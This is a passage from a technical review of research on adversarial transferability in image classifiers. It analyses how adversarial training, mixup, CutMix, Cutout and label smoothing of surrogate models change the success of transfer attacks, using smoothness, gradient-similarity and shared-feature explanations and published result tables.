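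*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion about flatness. It presents another bound on transfer error and argues that this bound justifies the link between flatness and transfer. The bound's second component is the discrepancy between the models on adversarial images, which the proposed attack addresses by using several diverse surrogates. The paper therefore differs from Fan and colleagues mostly in emphasis. Flatness contributes to both bounds, but it is not enough if the models differ too much.

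## Controlled experiments: adversarial training at increasing strength

Adversarial training is convenient for testing the account because a single number, the perturbation size used in training, controls its strength. A researcher can raise that number step by step while keeping the architecture, the data and the rest of the training the same.

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates at seven strengths on each dataset, from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. They computed each training image's perturbation using ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNette. At each strength, they measured smoothness, gradient similarity to several standard targets, and transfer success.

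Most of these perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in training, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 4.6 of the 255 levels. At length 0.01, the change is about a twentieth of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. ImageNette images have 49 times as many pixel values, so a perturbation of length 5 changes each value by only about 3.3 levels. Measured per pixel value, the strength ranges for the two datasets are therefore closer than the lengths suggest.

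### The shape of the three curves

The measured curves have the shapes that Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires. As training strength increases, the surrogate's curvature drops steeply and then levels off, its gradient similarity to the standard targets declines gradually throughout, and transfer success rises and then falls.

Adversarial training at the lowest strength used on CIFAR-10, 0.01, barely reduces gradient similarity. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target was 0.141 when the surrogate had standard training and 0.139 when it had adversarial training.

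These experiments are still weak evidence that smoothness and similarity cause the changes in transfer. The researchers set the training strength, and smoothness and similarity both changed as a result. Any other property that improves quickly and then levels off could replace smoothness in the explanation, and any that worsens steadily could replace similarity.

Two such properties are the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe both as acceptable throughout, but their 90% accuracy floor applied to the gradient penalties and SAM, and strong adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. It also makes the surrogate harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 4/255 produces perturbations of length at most 0.87, which a surrogate trained at strength 1 is trained to resist. If the attack fails on the surrogate, gradient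 similarity is not needed to explain why it fails on the target. This is less of a concern on ImageNette, where the same budget allows a length of 6.1, which exceeds the strongest training used.

### Where weak adversarial training helps and where it hurts

Zhang and colleagues also give detailed success rates for one adversarially trained surrogate per dataset. These surrogates were nearly as accurate as the standard ones on unaltered test images (94.3% against 94.4% on CIFAR-10, 96.0% against 96.7% on ImageNette), so accuracy cannot explain much of the difference in transfer. The table shows their success rates in untargeted attacks, with the change from standard training in percentage points.

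| Collection | Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 59.0% (+4.7) | 87.8% (+7.9) | 96.9% (+4.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 50.3% (+8.0) | 82.7% (+11.3) | 95.8% (+5.2) |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 53.3% (−0.3) | 84.7% (+4.6) | 96.0% (+2.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 65.3% (−5.4) | 92.2% (−0.8) | 98.6% (0.0) |
| ImageNette | VGG16 | 14.7% (+3.5) | 52.1% (+23.4) | 96.5% (+34.8) |
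| ImageNette | DenseNet121 | 20.5% (+3.0) | 68.7% (+26.0) | 98.8% (+17.4) |
| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 15.3% (+7.7) | 59.3% (+41.0) | 97.5% (+48.2) |
| ImageNette | Xception | 15.7% (+7.0) | 52.3% (+33.8) | 95.7% (+51.6) |

The gains are much larger on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10, partly because ImageNette's baseline success rates are lower. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 also have lower baselines and larger gains than untargeted ones. At 8/255, their success rises from 39.4% to 60.7% on ResNet50 and from 32.7% to 52.4% on VGG16.

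DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 is the clearest exception. At a budget of 4/255, success with PGD falls from 70.7% to 65.3%, slightly more than the combined error margins of 2.0 and 2.7 points. Smoothness and gradient similarity could still explain this drop. Standard surrogates already transfer very well to DenseNet121, possibly because their gradients are unusually similar to its own, and at a small budget, losing similarity should reduce success more than gaining smoothness increases it. With AutoAttack, however, success at the same budget rises from 58.6% to 61.0%, with error margins wide enough to allow a small change in either direction. The drop seen with PGD may therefore not be a general property of the two models.

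### The best strength depends on the attack and the target

Zhang and colleagues report that the best training strength differs between datasets and between attack budgets, and infer that the relative importance of smoothness and similarity differs too. If smoothness matters more at larger budgets, the best training strength should increase with the budget. The ImageNette rows are consistent with this, since the same surrogate has a small advantage at 4/255 and a very large one at 16/255. But a larger budget also makes a robust surrogate easier to fool, which would produce the same pattern.

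Correlations across all the paper's surrogates, including those trained with other recipes, also suggest that smoothness matters more relative to gradient similarity as the attack's perturbation budget grows. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation of smoothness with transfer success rises from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while that of gradient similarity falls from 0.91 to 0.76. The pattern is weaker on ImageNette, where the correlation for similarity against DenseNet121 falls only from about 0.86 to 0.85.

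In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) report earlier experiments on the full ImageNet dataset that show two further influences on the peak. They used ResNet50 surrogates that other researchers had trained at strengths between 0 and 5, chose 1,000 images from different classes, and gave each image a random wrong class as its target. Their attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. It added momentum to the steps, randomly resized and cropped the image before computing each gradient, and blurred the gradient.

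The experiments compared several loss functions for the attack, including cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, and the logit loss, which raises the surrogate's raw score for the chosen class. The targets included convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, and two transformer-based models, which process an image as a set of patches. These two were ViT, an image classifier, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for three training strengths.

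| Target | Logit, 0 | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 | Cross-entropy, 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
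| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |

With the logit loss, success against the convolutional targets peaks at a strength of about 0.1. At strength 1, the surrogate's attacks transfer less successfully than a standard surrogate's to DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge. Against ViT and CLIP, strength 1 works better than 0.1, so the best strength depends on the target.

Which training strength transfers better also depends on the attacker's loss function. With the logit loss, strength 0.1 beats strength 1 on all eight convolutional targets in the comparison, but with cross-entropy, strength 1 wins on six of them. The surrogates and targets are the same in both cases, so smoothness and gradient similarity, as Zhang and colleagues define them, are also the same and cannot explain the reversal. One could reply that the cross-entropy attack is less effective and therefore falls outside the conditions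 of the claim, or one could measure both quantities with the attacker's loss. Either way, a surrogate's quality would depend partly on the attack.

### Why adversarial training reduces curvature

The adversarial training objective for one image can be split into the ordinary loss and the extra loss that the perturbation causes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\Big].$$

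The bracket measures how far the loss can rise near the image. Zhang and colleagues assume that the training image is at a local minimum of the loss, so that the loss rises in every direction from it. The gradient is then zero, and the leading term of the Taylor expansion is the curvature term:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\ell(x)\big).$$

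Adversarial training adds a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the quantity that defines local smoothness. The penalty has weight $\epsilon^2/2$, so training with a larger $\epsilon$ should give a smoother model.

The assumption of a local minimum conflicts with the rest of the account. If the gradient at the image were exactly zero, its direction would be undefined, and so would its cosine with the target's gradient. In real networks the gradient is short but not zero, and the bracket also contains a slope term. To second order, and with $\lambda_{\max}$ positive, the bracket is at most

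$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\ell(x)\big).$$

At a strength of 0.01, the weight on the gradient's length is 0.01 and the weight on curvature is 0.00005, so the two terms are equal only if the curvature is 200 times the gradient's length. At a strength of 1, the curvature only has to be twice the gradient's length. The argument is therefore weakest at low strengths, where the measured curvature drops fastest.

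A penalty on the gradient's length could still explain the drop in curvature. In the single-score model from the theory section, the curvature equals the gradient's length multiplied by $kp$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Shortening the gradient without raising $k$ therefore also lowers the curvature. But in that model a change in curvature need not affect transfer, so the drop alone does not show that weak adversarial training keeps an attack's direction stable.

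### Attacks on adversarially trained targets

The decline is in gradient similarity to standard targets. Gradient similarity is measured between two models, so training can lower a surrogate's similarity to one target while raising it to another. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet18 surrogate had an average gradient cosine of 0.131 with an adversarially trained VGG16 target. Adversarially training the surrogate at strength 0.01 raised this to 0.178 but slightly lowered the cosine with a standard VGG16.

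Transfer changes accordingly. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 targets that they had adversarially trained at strengths of 0.01 and 0.05, and compared a standard surrogate with one trained at the same strength as the target:

| Strength of target's training | Untargeted, standard surrogate | Untargeted, matched surrogate | Targeted, standard surrogate | Targeted, matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
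| 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 20.2% | 43.0% |
| 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 4.8% | 35.5% |

Matching the surrogate to the target helps more against the target with stronger adversarial training. These gains can't be attributed to gradient similarity alone, because the matched surrogates are also smoother than the standard surrogate.

Another surrogate was trained with a penalty on the length of the input gradient. Its cosine with the adversarially trained VGG16 was 0.174, almost the same as the 0.178 of the matched, adversarially trained surrogate. It fooled the target trained at strength 0.01 in 91.2% of cases, against 77.0% for the matched surrogate. Gradient penalties generally gave Zhang and colleagues their smoothest models, so this result fits their prediction that the smoother surrogate transfers better when similarity is equal. It also shows that an attacker can fool the target without copying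 its training.

On ImageNet, Springer and colleagues attacked targets trained at strength 3. Images crafted on standard surrogates hardly transferred, even though the perturbations were larger than those the targets were trained to resist. Transfer success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. A surrogate too robust for attacking standard models can therefore be a good choice for attacking robust ones.

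The adversarially trained ResNet18 and VGG16 have a higher gradient cosine (0.178) than the same two architectures with standard training (0.141). Under the distribution-shift hypothesis, training on the same kind of data aligns gradients, so matched surrogates should do well. That does not explain the difference between these pairs, because training is matched within each. Something about adversarial training itself seems to make the two architectures more alike.

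### The shared-features explanation

Springer and colleagues propose a different reason why slightly robust surrogates work well. They define a feature as a number the network computes from an image to represent how strongly some pattern is present. They mainly study the features in the penultimate layer, which the network uses to make its final classification. They call a feature non-robust if a small change to the image can easily alter it, and robust otherwise.

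Springer and colleagues argue that standard networks use both kinds of features and that two standard networks may have few features in common. An attack on one can succeed by exploiting a few fragile features that the other lacks. A slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested, so attacks on it transfer more widely. As adversarial training gets stronger, the surrogate uses fewer of the non-robust features on which standard targets still rely. The attack doesn't change those unused features, so transfer declines. They present this last step as speculation.

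To test the overlap, they altered one picture, within a budget of 16/255, until the surrogate's penultimate layer responded to it much as it did to a second picture. They then gave the altered picture and the second picture to a target network and measured the cosine between its responses. They used 990 starting pictures and 10 pictures to imitate, which made 9,900 pairs for each surrogate.

As training strength increases, the average cosine similarity rises and then falls, as transfer success does. For VGG16 on ImageNet, it is 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 at strength 0.1 and 0.333 at strength 5. For ViT, it rises from 0.066 to 0.206 at strengths 0.25 and 0.5, then falls to 0.086 at strength 5. For CLIP, it peaks at strength 1. DenseNet121 starts with the highest cosine of the twelve targets, 0.672, and gains the least, which is consistent with the small benefit of adversarial training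 against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the cosine peaks at strengths of about 0.03 to 0.05, and the gains are mostly smaller than on ImageNet.

However, this test cannot rule out the smoothness explanation, because imitating features is itself a transfer attack. The attacker follows gradients through the surrogate and checks the result on another network. If a smoother surrogate helps ordinary attacks transfer, it should also help attacks on the penultimate layer transfer, even if its features are no more widely shared.

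Other work supports the idea that robustness makes networks more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), cited in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), found that similarity between architectures increases with robustness. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by whether they ignore the same changes to an image. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with two ResNet and two VGG architectures, adversarially trained networks ignored many of the same changes even when their architectures differed. Adversarial training also increased the overlap between a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

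These findings help explain transfer between robust models, including the high cosine similarity of the adversarially trained pair. They are less useful for explaining attacks from a slightly robust surrogate on a standard target, because the two models are trained differently. In the same experiments on shared invariances, the overlap between ResNets dropped when one had standard training and the other adversarial training. This drop fits the decline in transfer at high training strengths better than the rise at low ones.

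### Observations that would separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap. A feature is fragile if a small change to the image can alter it sharply, so a network that no longer uses its most fragile features will usually have a smoother loss. Evidence that slightly robust surrogates are smoother, or have more stable features, therefore supports both explanations.

The cosine at low strength is more informative. If a slightly robust surrogate shared more of the features that matter to a standard target, its gradients should align better with the target's. But at strength 0.01, its cosine with VGG16 was no higher than the standard surrogate's. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-features explanation, though only for one pair of architectures. Shared features could still matter for larger changes to the image, which the gradient at the original image does not capture.

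An attacker can also smooth the gradients during the attack, for example by averaging them over slightly altered copies of the image. This requires no retraining, so the surrogate's features stay the same. If attacks from a standard surrogate then transferred as well as attacks from a slightly robust one, smoothness would be enough to explain the robust surrogate's advantage. The ImageNet experiments come close to this test, since the random resizing and momentum in the attack have a similar smoothing effect. Using a slightly robust surrogate still raised success against VGG16 with the logit loss from 40.0% to 78.8%. Either this smoothing was too crude, or adversarial training contributes something besides smoothness.

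The theory section's comparison of single-step and multi-step attacks would be a cleaner test, because a surrogate trained at strength 0.01 and the standard surrogate have almost the same gradient similarity to a standard VGG16. Under the smoothness explanation, the adversarially trained surrogate should have almost no advantage in a single-step attack but gain one as the number of steps increases. A clear advantage after one step would suggest a difference that neither average smoothness nor average gradient similarity captures.

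The later peaks for ViT and CLIP also test whether smoothness and gradient similarity explain transfer. A surrogate's smoothness does not depend on the target, so if these two factors explain the later peaks, gradient similarity to the transformers should decline later than similarity to the convolutional targets, or even rise at first. If it declined in the same way for both, explaining the peaks would require weighting smoothness differently for each kind of target or adding a third quantity, such as feature overlap.

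## Controlled experiments: mixup, CutMix and Cutout

Mixup, CutMix and Cutout are data augmentation methods, which modify training images, usually to make a model more accurate on new ones. They change images far more visibly than weak adversarial training does and are not designed to smooth the loss, so they are a useful test of the distribution-shift hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts that all three lower a surrogate's gradient similarity to standard targets.

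Zhang and colleagues found that mixup and CutMix make surrogates much worse, even when they affect only a tenth of the training images. Cutout does little harm at its weakest setting and moderate harm at its strongest. Gradient similarity mostly falls as predicted, but it does not explain why CutMix does more damage than mixup.

### How the three recipes change the training data

Mixup blends two randomly chosen training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

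$$\tilde{x}=b\,x_i+(1-b)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=b\,y_i+(1-b)\,y_j.$$

Each label is a list of probabilities, one per class, and $b$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If $x_i$ shows a cat, $x_j$ shows a dog and $b$ is 0.7, the mixed image looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another:

$$\tilde{x}=M_b\odot x_i+(1-M_b)\odot x_j.$$

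$M_b$ is a grid of ones and zeros showing which image each pixel comes from, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Like mixup, CutMix blends the labels, but it weights each label by the proportion of the area that its image occupies.

Cutout blanks out a random region of the image, at most $M$ pixels wide and $M$ pixels high, and keeps the original label.

For mixup and CutMix, the strength is the probability $p$ of applying the recipe to a training image. Zhang and colleagues used values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.1, a CIFAR-10 surrogate still trains on each image unmixed in about 180 of its 200 passes through the data. For Cutout, the strength is the mask size $M$, which ranged from 8 to 24 on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 160 on ImageNette. Depending on $M$, the largest possible mask covers 6% to 56% of a CIFAR-10 image and 13% to 51% of an ImageNette image.

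### The distribution-shift hypothesis

The formal version of the hypothesis compares two surrogates. One, $F_D$, learns from the original distribution of images and labels, $D$. The other, $F_{D'}$, learns from an altered distribution $D'$. The target $G_D$ also learns from $D$. If $D$ and $D'$ are far enough apart, the hypothesis says that

$$\tilde{S}_D(F_{D'},G_D)<\tilde{S}_D(F_D,G_D)$$

is likely to hold, where $\tilde{S}_D$ is the average gradient similarity on original images.

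This hypothesis is hard to test strictly, because Zhang and colleagues do not say how to measure the distance between $D$ and $D'$ or how large it must be. If a recipe leaves similarity unchanged, one can always reply that the shift was too small. But the hypothesis makes a clear prediction within a single recipe, since raising $p$ or $M$ moves the training data further from the original.

Comparing how far different augmentations shift the training data requires a distance measure, and measures that ignore the labels rank the augmentations in the wrong order. Cutout has no probability setting, so it presumably alters almost every training image, while mixup at $p=0.1$ leaves 90% unchanged. With large masks, Cutout also changes more pixel values in total. Judged by the images alone, strong Cutout is therefore a bigger shift than weak mixup and should do more harm, but in the experiments it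 does less.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing labels harms gradient similarity more than changing pixels. They reached this conclusion after seeing the results, and they support it with intuition rather than a derivation. But the formula for mixup suggests a reason why it could be true. Suppose that a network's output probabilities $f$ fit the mixup examples exactly, so that

$$f\big(b\,x_i+(1-b)\,x_j\big)=b\,y_i+(1-b)\,y_j$$

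for every $b$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $b$ gives

$$J(\tilde{x})\,(x_i-x_j)=y_i-y_j,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Mixup thus specifies how quickly the output should change along the line between two training images. Standard training specifies the output only at the images themselves. No real network fits every mixture exactly, but training pushes it in this direction, and the input gradient of the loss is computed from the same derivatives.

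CutMix similarly requires the output to change in proportion to the area of the patch, whatever the patch shows. A corner of sky from a photograph of an aeroplane counts as much towards "aeroplane" as a piece of wing of the same size. Cutout only requires the output to stay the same when part of the image is removed, and a standard network already behaves this way for parts of the image that it does not rely on.

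These experiments do not isolate the effect of the labels, because mixup and CutMix also combine content from two images. An experiment could separate the two effects by mixing only images of the same class, which leaves the labels unchanged, or by pasting in patches without adjusting the label. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

### Effects on transfer

The table gives untargeted success rates at a budget of 8/255, for surrogates trained with each recipe at its weakest and strongest settings.

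| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10: ResNet50 | CIFAR-10: DenseNet121 | ImageNette: VGG16 | ImageNette: DenseNet121 | ImageNette: MobileNetV2 | ImageNette: Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| Mixup, weakest | 57.1% | 74.0% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Mixup, strongest | 31.3% | 40.7% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| CutMix, weakest | 46.4% | 62.8% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
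| CutMix, strongest | 19.5% | 22.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Cutout, weakest | 78.7% | 92.3% | 28.3% | 40.5% | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| Cutout, strongest | 63.9% | 80.4% | 25.1% | 34.5% | 17.3% | 15.9% |

In every column, Cutout surrogates transfer best, mixup surrogates second best and CutMix surrogates worst when compared at matching ends of their ranges. Repeat runs with AutoAttack largely preserve this order.

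The most surprising result is how much even a little mixing reduces transfer. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, applying mixup to one image in ten lowers transfer success by 22.8 percentage points, and raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it by another 25.8. With CutMix, the first step lowers it by 33.5 points and the second by 26.9. If distribution shift causes these losses, the shift does not need to be large.

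The losses are even greater in targeted attacks. Against ResNet50, attacks from standard surrogates succeed 39.4% of the time at 8/255. This falls to 17.0% and then 6.1% with mixup, to 10.7% and then 2.8% with CutMix, and to 35.8% and then 17.4% with Cutout. Mixup and CutMix surrogates still do worse than standard ones with a larger attack budget. On ImageNette at 16/255, untargeted attacks from standard surrogates fool DenseNet121 81.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for surrogates trained with the strongest CutMix.

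Some of the ImageNette success rates are so low that they may not reflect the attack. An ordinary ImageNette classifier misclassifies about 3% of unaltered test images. If the success rates include such errors, a rate of 6.7% is only a few points above the target's ordinary error rate. The strongest mixup and CutMix surrogates on ImageNette are easier to compare at 16/255, where their success rates against VGG16 are 29.3% and 19.3%, respectively.

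In a few cases, weak Cutout gives slightly higher success rates than standard training, for example 91.8% instead of 90.6% against VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to slightly better smoothness and a milder loss of similarity. This explanation is unnecessary, since the 1.2-point difference in this example is smaller than the error margins of 1.5 and 1.9 points. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their finding that Cutout mostly makes CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

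### Gradient similarity falls, but there is little trade-off

Mixup and CutMix greatly reduce gradient similarity to standard targets on both datasets, and stronger augmentation generally reduces it more. Cutout reduces it slightly on CIFAR-10 and leaves it near the baseline on ImageNette. The prediction that altered data lowers similarity therefore holds for five of the six combinations of augmentation and dataset.

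A mixup surrogate's gradients align much better with those of a mixup-trained target than a standard surrogate's do. This further supports the hypothesis, because it shows that mixup moves a network's gradients towards something shared by other mixup-trained networks but not by standard ones, rather than simply scrambling them.

Smoothness changes less consistently. On CIFAR-10, all three augmentations mostly make surrogates less smooth, though smoothness doesn't fall steadily as augmentation strength increases. On ImageNette, smoothness rises and falls with no clear pattern and varies considerably between training runs.

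Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of adversarial training on transfer to a gain in smoothness that competes with a loss of similarity. On CIFAR-10, mixup and CutMix mostly reduce both, so their account clearly predicts that transfer should fall, and it does. But this result doesn't show how much each quantity contributes, because transfer could also fall if only one of them mattered.

ImageNette is more informative because smoothness and gradient similarity behave differently there. As mixup and CutMix get stronger, transfer and gradient similarity both decline steadily, while smoothness does not. Differences between training runs also suggest that smoothness has no strong effect on transfer from these surrogates. Their smoothness varies widely across three random seeds, yet at 16/255 the error margins on transfer for weak mixup and CutMix are between 0.5 and 4.1 points, and all but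 one are smaller than the margin for standard training against the same target.

The problem could also lie in how Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness. Training on blended labels tends to keep a network from becoming extremely confident, and in the single-score model from the theory section, lower confidence alone can raise curvature at the original image almost fivefold without changing transfer. Some of the apparent loss of smoothness on CIFAR-10 may therefore have no effect on transfer. Measuring how far the gradient's direction turns along the attack path would show whether the surrogates are less smooth in a way that does affect it.

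### Similarity does not separate mixup from CutMix

Zhang and colleagues report the average gradient cosine between ResNet18 surrogates and a standard VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. These values can be used to check whether similarity alone ranks the recipes correctly by transfer. They do not give the strength at which they measured each recipe, so the table shows transfer to VGG16 at the lowest and highest strengths.

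| Surrogate's training | Average cosine with VGG16 | Success at 8/255, weakest | Success at 8/255, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6% | 15.7% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1% | 27.6% |

Ranking surrogates by gradient similarity correctly puts Cutout between standard training and the two mixing recipes, but it doesn't separate mixup from CutMix. Their cosine similarities are nearly equal, and Zhang and colleagues also rank the two as equally harmful to similarity in their conference slides. Yet mixup surrogates fool VGG16 about 12 percentage points more often than CutMix surrogates at either end of the range.

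Smoothness could account for the difference if CutMix surrogates are considerably less smooth than mixup surrogates. Mixup's advantage should then grow with the attack budget, and for the strongest surrogates it does, from 4.7 points at 4/255 to 11.9 at 8/255 and 20.5 at 16/255. But almost any advantage would grow this way, because both success rates start close to the target's ordinary error rate when the budget is small. The paper's discussion of smoothness does not compare the two recipes directly and describes the effects of both as irregular.

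Alternatively, the average cosine at unaltered images may miss an effect of CutMix. It could obscure differences between images, for example if CutMix preserved alignment on images that are already easy to attack and destroyed it on the rest. The two kinds of surrogate could also be equally well aligned with the target at the start of an attack, then differ in alignment as the image changes. Measuring the cosine at each step of the attack would distinguish between these explanations.

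### Why Cutout does little harm on ImageNette

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain why Cutout lowers similarity on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNette. Removing some pixels during fine-tuning may not be enough to erase what a network learned from whole photographs during pretraining.

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because mixup and CutMix surrogates on ImageNette had the same pretraining and still lost much of their similarity. Relative to the standard surrogate, weak mixup lowered the success rate against DenseNet121 by 47% on ImageNette and 20% on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning was also not especially gentle, since its peak learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates, was ten times the rate used for training from scratch on CIFAR-10. If pretraining protects similarity against Cutout only, Cutout must also be a weaker disturbance than mixup or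 CutMix.

Image size and random cropping could also contribute. A large photograph contains more redundant detail than a 32×32-pixel image, so a network can often recognize the object from what Cutout leaves visible. ImageNet training commonly uses random crops, which remove large parts of the picture, so a pretrained surrogate may already handle incomplete objects well. Mask size is a less likely cause, because at the strongest setting the masks cover similar shares of the image on both datasets. Training an ImageNette surrogate from scratch with Cutout would test the fine-tuning explanation directly.

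On ImageNette, strong Cutout also reduces transfer success against DenseNet121 from 42.7% to 34.5%, a drop larger than the combined error margins of 3.5 and 2.3 points. Gradient similarity stays close to the baseline, so it does not obviously explain this drop. Either a small decline in similarity has a disproportionate effect, or the drop comes from smoothness or some other property.

### Better generalization with worse transfer

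A model generalizes well if it performs about as well on new images as on its training images. It seems natural to expect such a model to be a good surrogate too, since generalization and transfer both involve success on something unseen. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wang and Farnia argued for this connection in 2022. They found that both improved with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer of a network can amplify changes in its input.

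The augmentation results contradict a general rule that more accurate surrogates transfer better. On CIFAR-10, the strongest mixup raised the surrogate's test accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1%, removing almost a third of its errors, but the attack success rate against ResNet50 fell from 79.9% to 31.3%. CutMix raised accuracy to 95.9% and lowered the success rate to 19.5%. The lower bound subtracts the surrogate's error rate, so better accuracy should help an attacker slightly, but a gain of less than two points cannot offset losses of this size.

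The gap between training and test accuracy follows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the strongest mixup narrowed it from 5.6 to 3.9 points. The gap is less useful on ImageNette, where the strongest CutMix surrogate reached 82.5% on training images and 97.7% on test images, a gap of −15.3 points. This is probably because the training figure includes mixed images, which are harder to classify. Test accuracy is a better basis for comparison. It also rose, from 96.7% to 97.7%, while attack success against DenseNet121 fell from 42.7% to 9.3%. All these accuracies come from a single random seed.

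Conversely, a surrogate with a large generalization gap can transfer well. Of the CIFAR-10 surrogates whose accuracy Zhang and colleagues list, the one trained with a penalty on the length of the input gradient had the largest gap, 7.2 points, but transferred much better than a standard surrogate.

Wang and Farnia's result can still be correct for spectral normalization. Zhang and colleagues point out that limiting the amplification in each layer also limits the length of the input gradient, and they expect this to make the loss smoother. If so, spectral normalization improves both generalization and transfer, but neither improvement causes the other. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the limit on the gradient's length is loose, and the paper does not measure the smoothness of surrogates trained with spectral normalization.

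### Other uses of mixed images

One successful method for training surrogates, Dark Surrogate Model, does use CutMix. It trains a new surrogate to imitate the output of an existing model, called the teacher, on images altered by CutMix. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested it and many other transfer attacks under the same settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-type images and a budget of 16/255.

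Its attacks fooled VGG16 in 96.5% of cases, compared with 57.9% for a momentum-based attack on an ordinary ResNet50. The benchmark also includes other convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. Averaged over all twelve models and defences other than ResNet50, its attacks succeeded in 56.3% of cases, compared with 33.1% for the momentum-based attack.

The comparison changes the surrogate's training in several ways at once, so it does not show that CutMix itself improves transfer. The teacher may be responsible for the gain. Model Alignment, another method in the same benchmark, fine-tunes a surrogate so that its predictions agree with those of an independently trained model. It averaged 63.6% on the same twelve, and the benchmark's description of the method does not mention CutMix.

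The teacher could also replace CutMix's labels, which are normally set by area, with its own predicted probabilities for the mixed image. If the area-based labels cause most of the loss in gradient similarity, replacing them should avoid much of it. Comparing a surrogate trained with the teacher and CutMix to one trained with the teacher alone would show whether mixing the images adds anything.

Mixing images while crafting the attack also helps. Admix adds a small portion of an image from another class before computing each gradient, which raised the average over the twelve from 33.1% to 53.0%. A method that blends the image with a restyled version of itself reached 70.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of such methods to averaging gradients over several altered copies, which reduces their variance. These attacks don't change the surrogate's weights or its training data,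 so their success is compatible with the harm that mixup and CutMix do when used in training.

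## Controlled experiments: label smoothing

Label smoothing is a better test than Mixup or CutMix of whether altered labels alone can make a surrogate worse, because those methods also change the images. It also produces the clearest trade-off in the data between smoothness and gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger label smoothing makes surrogates steadily smoother on both datasets, but their gradient similarity to standard targets drops sharply, and their attacks succeed less often against every target.

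On CIFAR-10, part of this loss seems to depend on using PGD as the attack. Soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, can produce a better surrogate than standard training when they come from another trained network instead of a fixed formula, so they are not harmful in themselves.

### How label smoothing changes the gradient

A standard label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share $p$ away from the correct class $y$ and divides it equally among the other $m-1$ classes:

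$$q_y=1-p,\qquad q_k=\frac{p}{m-1}\quad\text{for } k\neq y.$$

Zhang and colleagues used values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5. With ten classes, $p = 0.1$ gives the correct class a probability of 90% and each wrong class about 1.1%.

A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $f_k$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_k q_k\log f_k$, and its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $f_k-q_k$. With standard labels, this derivative reaches zero only if the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which would take an infinite lead in score. Training therefore keeps widening the lead. With smoothed labels, the derivative is zero when the correct class leads every other class by

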